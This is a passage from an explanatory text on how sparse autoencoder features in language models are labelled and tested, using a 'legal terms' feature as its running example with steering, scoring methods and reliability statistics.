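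This evidence is vivid but easy to overinterpret, because the model never normally processes a list of English numerals with the Arabic feature at its maximum. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that a successful intervention can bypass the model's normal computation, so it may not show what the feature does without intervention. If turning up a feature makes a recipe mention courts, we know that the feature can cause legal writing, but not that it does so when the model reads a contract.

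The result can also depend on how far the researcher turns the feature up, so testing only one strength can miss some effects. One feature that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied seemed, from its top examples, to be about an AI disclaiming human qualities. With no steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When they added the feature's direction with a strength of 500, about a third of the typical length of the model's vectors, the model switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of the samples were fully coherent. At 1,000, the disclaimers disappeared completely.

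They also pushed the model in random directions that distorted its vectors by the same amount. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 samples when they suppressed the three features together, but in only 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The random directions still reduced the variety of the model's words by about a third, so a steering experiment on a legal feature should include them as a comparison.

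No published ablation or steering experiment seems to examine a legal-looking SAE feature individually. Large studies that steer thousands of random features have probably included some legal-looking ones, but they report averages. Zhang and Ashley leave such interventions on their trade-secret features to future work. They suggest suppressing or amplifying a feature to see whether the model's output depends on it, and checking whether a model that confuses "could reverse-engineer" with "did" relies on the same feature for both. For now, the evidence that any of the eight features affects legal writing comes only from output weights and from results for other kinds of features.

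### Should the effects decide the name?

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that a label based only on activating text leaves out the feature's effect on the model's output. One of their example features fires mainly on text about business and competition, and makes words about war more likely. Only together do these two observations suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

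In one study, researchers steered a model with one feature and with two random ones, then asked a judge model which of the three sets of texts matched the first feature's label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAE features from Gemma 2's main activation vectors, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with labels based on activating text and 57% with labels based on output weights. Labels based on activating text usually did better on a separate test of which text activates the feature. Labels that combined the two kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

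They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar in only 41% of cases, so two accurate labels for one feature can easily differ. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in 13% they had no clear connection.

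The opposing view is that what a feature detects and how it affects the output are separate facts, and that neither should overrule the other. Arad and colleagues' evidence supports this, since few of their features scored high on both detection and effect. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* compares whole SAEs and finds only a weak link between how interpretable they are and how well they steer a model (a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.3). At that correlation, the more interpretable of two SAEs would also steer better only about 65% of the time, ignoring ties.

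Knowing what the label is for resolves much of the disagreement. Someone searching documents for legal language only needs to know when the feature fires, while someone trying to change the model's writing needs to know how it affects the next word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues are right that a full account of the feature's role in the model needs both, but "tracks legal vocabulary" is a claim about when the feature fires. The Gemma feature that makes "filed" and "suing" more likely could fit that label by firing reliably on legal terms, but turning it up to get more legal vocabulary in general would probably produce text about lawsuits.

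## What should the feature be called, and how are names tested?

An SAE can have more than 100,000 features, too many to test each one with contrast sentences and ablations, so most labels are generated by a language model shown a few dozen passages. The label often comes with a score for how well it predicts the feature's activations. Anyone who uses a feature labeled "legal terms" has to decide how much to trust the label and the score.

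### How people and models write labels

A person usually labels a feature by reading its dashboard and describing the pattern in a phrase. A language model does much the same from a prompt, and Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 up to 49 passages per feature. The right-hand column shows how each group of passages might help with a legal-looking feature.

| Passages | Number | How they help |
|---|---|---|
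| From the strongest activation interval | 10 | They show the main pattern |
| From 12 other intervals | 24 | They count against a label that fits only the strong firings |
| Chosen at random | 5 | They show what ordinary text looks like |
| The strongest tokens in other contexts | 10 | They show whether "court" is enough or the feature needs a legal context |

Claude also saw which interval each passage came from, the tokens with the highest and lowest output weights, and eight worked examples by people.

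Paulo and colleagues built an open-source version that can label a million features for about $200. It shows Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages, with the firing tokens marked and their activations listed. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than Llama's, and both were about as good as a person's. They instruct the model to give one short description and not to list possible interpretations. So a reader who sees only the label "legal terms" can't tell whether "formal prose" would have fitted the passages almost as well.

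The choice of passages can change the label completely. The table shows shortened labels for two features that Paulo and colleagues labeled twice. The scores are percentages of correct answers on two tests described below, where guessing would get 50%.

| Passages shown | Label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | A buffer that separates or protects things | 80% | 74% |
| Whole activation range | Buffers, zones and cushions, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 95% | 93% |
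| Strongest only | Food, or events that involve food | 89% | 89% |
| Whole activation range | Words near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 57% | 54% |

The buffer feature seems to respond partly to spelling, which the strongest passages didn't reveal. The food feature had a pattern that was obvious in the strongest passages but obscured by the weaker ones. Labels written from the whole range of passages scored better on average across more than 500 features, but because of cases like the food feature, it is worth writing one label from the strongest passages and one from the whole range, then testing both.

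### Three ways to score a label

In the usual tests, a second language model uses the label to predict the feature's activations on new passages. Suppose a feature fires only on verbs that report a court's decision, and its label is "legal terms".

In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons, the scorer predicts an activation for every token:

| | "The" | "court" | "upheld" | "the" | "statute" |
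|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation, a | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation, s | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The score is the correlation between the two rows. With averages of 1.8 and 4.4, it is

r = Σ(a − 1.8)(s − 4.4) / √[Σ(a − 1.8)² × Σ(s − 4.4)²] = 14.4 / √(64.8 × 67.2) ≈ 0.22

A perfect prediction scores 1, and unrelated predictions average about 0. The label scores low here, even though the feature fires only in legal sentences, because the scorer predicts strong activations on the wrong words.

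In detection, the scorer uses the label to judge only whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages that activate each feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't. Suppose the scorer, using the label "legal terms", recognizes 98 of the activating passages and wrongly accepts 4 of the non-activating ones. Its accuracy is (98 + 96) / 200, or 97%.

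That figure depends on half of the test passages activating the feature. If only 100 out of 10,000 ordinary passages do, the scorer will find 98 of them and wrongly accept 4% of the other 9,900, which is 396. When it predicts that the feature fires, it will be right only 20% of the time. Bricken and colleagues tried weighting their test passages by how common they are in real text, but then nearly all the weight fell on passages where the feature is off, so a label could score well by leading the scorer to predict zero almost everywhere.

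In fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues used on random networks, the scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked. The research group EleutherAI described a version in 2024 that used 50 correctly marked passages per feature and 20 with other tokens marked at random. In the invented sentence, a wrong mark on "the" is easy to reject, but the scorer would accept a wrong mark on "court", which would expose the problem with the name "legal terms". Even with random marks, EleutherAI's scorer did very badly at spotting the wrongly marked passages.

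The tests can give the same label very different scores. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose label, verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognize the right verbs once they were marked, but such verbs are so common that the label didn't help it choose between whole passages. The label "legal terms" could fail in the same way if the feature fires only on "party" in contracts.

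People also rated 81 of the labels against at least five passages each. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama would cost between $3,600 and $18,700 using simulation, compared with about $600 to $700 using either fuzzing or detection.

### The legal feature that scored 0.19

Cunningham and colleagues published simulation scores for the first five features of an SAE trained on layer 1. The order of the features is arbitrary, so they did not choose the legal feature for being especially good or bad.

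| GPT-4's label | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", with weaker activation for personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

For each feature, GPT-4 wrote a label from five of the 20 text fragments that activated the feature most strongly, each 64 tokens long. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the activations in five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. For the legal feature, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.19, so a straight-line fit to the predictions would account for only about 4% of the variation in its activations. This is too poor for the label to be used to predict where the feature fires.

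Chance is 0 on this test, whereas it is 0.5 on detection and fuzzing, so a score of 0.19 doesn't mean that the label did worse than guessing. Nor does it mean that 19% of the feature's firings are legal, or show that the feature is unrelated to law. Paulo and colleagues have a feature labeled "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" that also scored 0.19 on simulation but scored 0.97 on fuzzing. The scorer could predict that the feature fired in web addresses, but not on which part of the address. A case citation also has distinct parts, such as two names, a "v." and a date, and a feature that fires on only one of them would be hard to simulate for the same reason.

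Other possible explanations are that GPT-4 missed the pattern in its five fragments, that the feature is polysemantic, or that GPT-3.5 was a weak scorer. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama on average. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues more generally that such scores make it hard to separate how interpretable the feature is from the quality of the label and the test.

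The sample was also small. A standard approximation for the 95% interval around a correlation is

tanh(artanh r ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

If all 640 tokens were independent, the interval would run from 0.11 to 0.26. If each fragment counted as one observation, n would be 10 and the interval would run from −0.50 to 0.73. The right width is probably between these two, and the formula is only approximate for activations that are mostly zero.

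A researcher could learn more by splitting the label into "legal terms" and "court case references", which imply different activations, and scoring each separately on new fragments, preferably with a stronger scorer. If "court case references" scored 0.6 and "legal terms" scored 0.1, the original label was too broad. If no label scored well, the feature would be more likely to be polysemantic.

A high score can also mislead. In Bricken and colleagues' experiment with shuffled weights, features from the shuffled model had a higher median simulation score than those from the trained model. More of the shuffled model's features fired on a single token, and a label like "the word 'file'" is easy to test. A feature for the word "court" could therefore outscore a more interesting feature for court decisions.

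### Labels that miss the weaker firings

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) measured how much labels based on top examples leave out. They found 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B that each respond mainly to one language, and labeled them with Paulo and colleagues' tools. On average, the labels had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.64.

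Precision and recall swap their earlier roles here because the test treats the label as a prediction of the feature. A recall of 0.64 means that the scorer, using the label, recognized 64% of the test cases that activated the feature. A precision of 0.85 means that 85% of the cases the scorer accepted did activate the feature. A label that is too narrow therefore has low recall.

Andrylie and colleagues attribute the gap to the labels describing the strongest examples, while the test includes weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues' results support this. Their labels from top examples were more useful for ruling out passages where the feature was off, but less and less useful for detecting when it fired as the activation fell. They add that researchers can't see this flaw if they also test labels only on top examples, as they often do.

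For a legal-looking feature, a recall figure for each activation band would show where a label like "court rulings" stops working.

### How stable are the scores?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature keeps its score when researchers change something that shouldn't matter much. They used about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and measured reliability as

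reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within each feature)

A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score exactly. A value near 0 means that one score gives almost no information about how the feature will compare with others next time. The table gives Pythia's result first and Apertus's second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
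| The corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| The random draw of activating passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation scores were almost entirely unreliable from one draw of fragments to the next, so a different ten fragments might have given Cunningham and colleagues' legal feature a very different score. Averages can miss this problem. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora, even though individual features moved up and down the ranking. A search for an SAE's best-scoring legal feature could therefore find a different one with each draw.

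A change of corpus is harder to interpret, since a feature for contracts should do worse on computer code. But reliability was poor even between the Pile and C4, two general collections of text, and van der Ben and colleagues think this is mostly due to noise.

They conclude that fuzzing is too unreliable to use alone, although it agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. Both results can be right. A score's correlation with anything else can't normally exceed the square root of its reliability, so a correlation of 0.69 needs a reliability of at least 0.69², or 0.48. Fuzzing must therefore have been more reliable in Paulo and colleagues' setup than in the newer study, perhaps because the features differed more from each other or the samples were larger. A researcher with one legal feature can score its label on several draws and report the range, without settling how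 reliable fuzzing is in general.

### Trying to prove a label wrong

Random passages are a weak test of a legal label because few of them concern law. The label "legal terms" scored 97% on detection in the invented example above. Suppose the researcher replaces the 100 random passages with 100 legal ones that don't activate the feature, such as descriptions of leases and lawsuits with no decision in them. If the scorer wrongly accepts 90 of these, its accuracy falls to (98 + 10) / 200, or 54%. With a better label, "verbs that report what a court decided", the scorer might recognize 95 of the firings and reject 95 of the legal passages, for an accuracy of 95%.

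In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) apply this idea by looking for sentences that are similar to a feature's examples but don't activate it. They report that these sentences expose biases in existing labeling methods. They argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and don't account for polysemantic features. They instead describe a feature as a set of separate components and refine the description over several rounds, exploring alternatives in a tree. Both changes improved the labels. In this format, "legal terms and court case references" would become two components, and a researcher could drop one and keep the other.

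Difficult passages can also come from the top examples of a feature with a similar direction. If one feature fires on criminal sentencing and its neighbour fires on civil damages, the neighbour's top examples are a good test of the first feature's label. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels couldn't be used to distinguish such features.

Another way to test a label is to have a language model write passages from it alone and check whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI requested ten passages for each of 300 GPT-2 labels, and a significant fraction of the labels produced none that activated their features. The labels may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor passages. This test can also miss labels that are too narrow, because a model given the label "court rulings" will never write about a school board, even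 if the feature also fires on school boards' decisions. Catching those labels requires looking for firings that the label doesn't cover. Ma, Liang and colleagues covered errors in both directions in their earlier search for counterexamples to supposed reasoning features.

None of these tests shows whether the label describes how the feature affects the output. According to Paulo and colleagues, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) found that the usual scores don't accurately reflect how well an explanation predicts the effect of changing a neuron.

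Paulo and colleagues score the feature's effect directly. They generate text with and without an intervention on the feature, then measure how much reading the altered text raises the probability a scorer assigns to the label. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. One feature makes Gemma 2 9B write words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. If a legal-looking feature behaved like this, "promotes words about lawsuits" could be an accurate label even if "fires on words about lawsuits" was not.

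### When two labels disagree

Neuronpedia gives two labels for the Gemma feature for "legal". GPT-4o-mini wrote "references to legal terms and concepts", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "legal and legally". The name of Gemini's method includes logits, so Gemini probably saw the output weights, while the name of the other method includes only tokens and activations. Both the model and the method differed, so we can't tell from the page which one caused the disagreement.

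The feature fires on about 940 of the 3.1 million tokens that Neuronpedia searched, a density of 0.030%. Even if only 0.3% of those tokens were legal terms, the feature could fire on at most a tenth of them. The broad label therefore describes the feature's coverage badly, although every firing might fit it.

The narrow label, "the word 'legal' and its close variants", would be easy to test. If it is right, the feature should fire on "legal" in "she took notes on a yellow legal pad" and stay off throughout "the court upheld the statute". EleutherAI's check for features that ignore context puts an activating token among 19 random ones and records whether the feature still fires. If "legal" activates the feature in most of these random contexts, the narrow label is better than any name about legal concepts.

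Human and automated labels for the same feature can also differ. For one feature in Bricken and colleagues' SAE, the automated label describes it as firing on "words describing physical actions and states involving force or effort", while the human label is "Physical/human-body-related verbs". Among its top activations, Grindrod found phrases like "his knees flexed", "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared". Fluttering eyelids take little effort, so he concluded that the automated label was partly inaccurate and that the feature seems to fire on verbs that go with a body part.

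So top examples can correct a label as well as mislead the person writing one. But his reading, verbs that go with body parts, doesn't explain the firing he was trying to account for, which is on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick* about growing grim around the mouth. The activation there is only 8% of the feature's maximum, and "mouth" couldn't have affected it because the word comes after "growing". His reading may still be right for the strongest firings. The automated label came from passages across the whole activation range and might fit some of the weaker firings better.

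### Labels without example passages

A newer method, *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), labels features without requiring a choice of passages. It inserts a feature's decoder direction into a language model's activations and trains the model's later layers to describe the feature in words. After training, it can label features it has never seen, including those of separately trained SAEs. With a small adapter, it also works on features from other language models.

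This would help with a legal feature that has few examples in any available corpus. It would also prevent a corpus full of court opinions from making the feature look more legal than it is. But a feature's decoder direction doesn't determine when it fires. In the earlier example of absorption, the general legal feature kept its direction after it stopped firing on "plaintiff". A label based on the direction alone could be "legal terms", which leaves out that exception, so the label would still need testing on real text.

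### Writing a name that someone can test

A useful label states what triggers the feature, how broadly the claim applies and which corpus the evidence comes from. The published label for the feature that fires on "ruled" and "upheld" is "Legal terms and rulings", which describes the trigger only vaguely and omits the other two. The table shows the label rewritten using the 20 top examples described earlier.

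| Part of the label | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Verbs that report a decision by a court, judge or jury, such as "ruled", "upheld" and "affirmed" |
| Scope | The 20 strongest examples; nobody has checked weaker firings |
| Corpus | Mostly English news stories; nobody has checked contracts or statutes |
| Should fire | "Dismissed" in "the judge dismissed the claim" |
| Should stay off | "Plaintiff" in "the plaintiff moved to Ohio", and "ruled" in "the umpire ruled the ball out" |

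A dashboard has room for only a short phrase, which could be "court-decision verbs (top examples, news)". The rest can go in a note.

The name should be the narrowest one that fits the evidence. "The word 'ruled'" is too narrow because it leaves out eight of the 20 examples, and "legal terms" is too broad because it predicts firings on thousands of words that don't appear in the examples. If the name is "verbs that report what a court decided", a surprising test result will show how to change it. If the feature fires just as strongly on verbs that report an umpire's decision, the name should become "verbs that report an official decision". If it doesn't fire on "dismissed", the researcher should go back to listing the verbs known to activate it.
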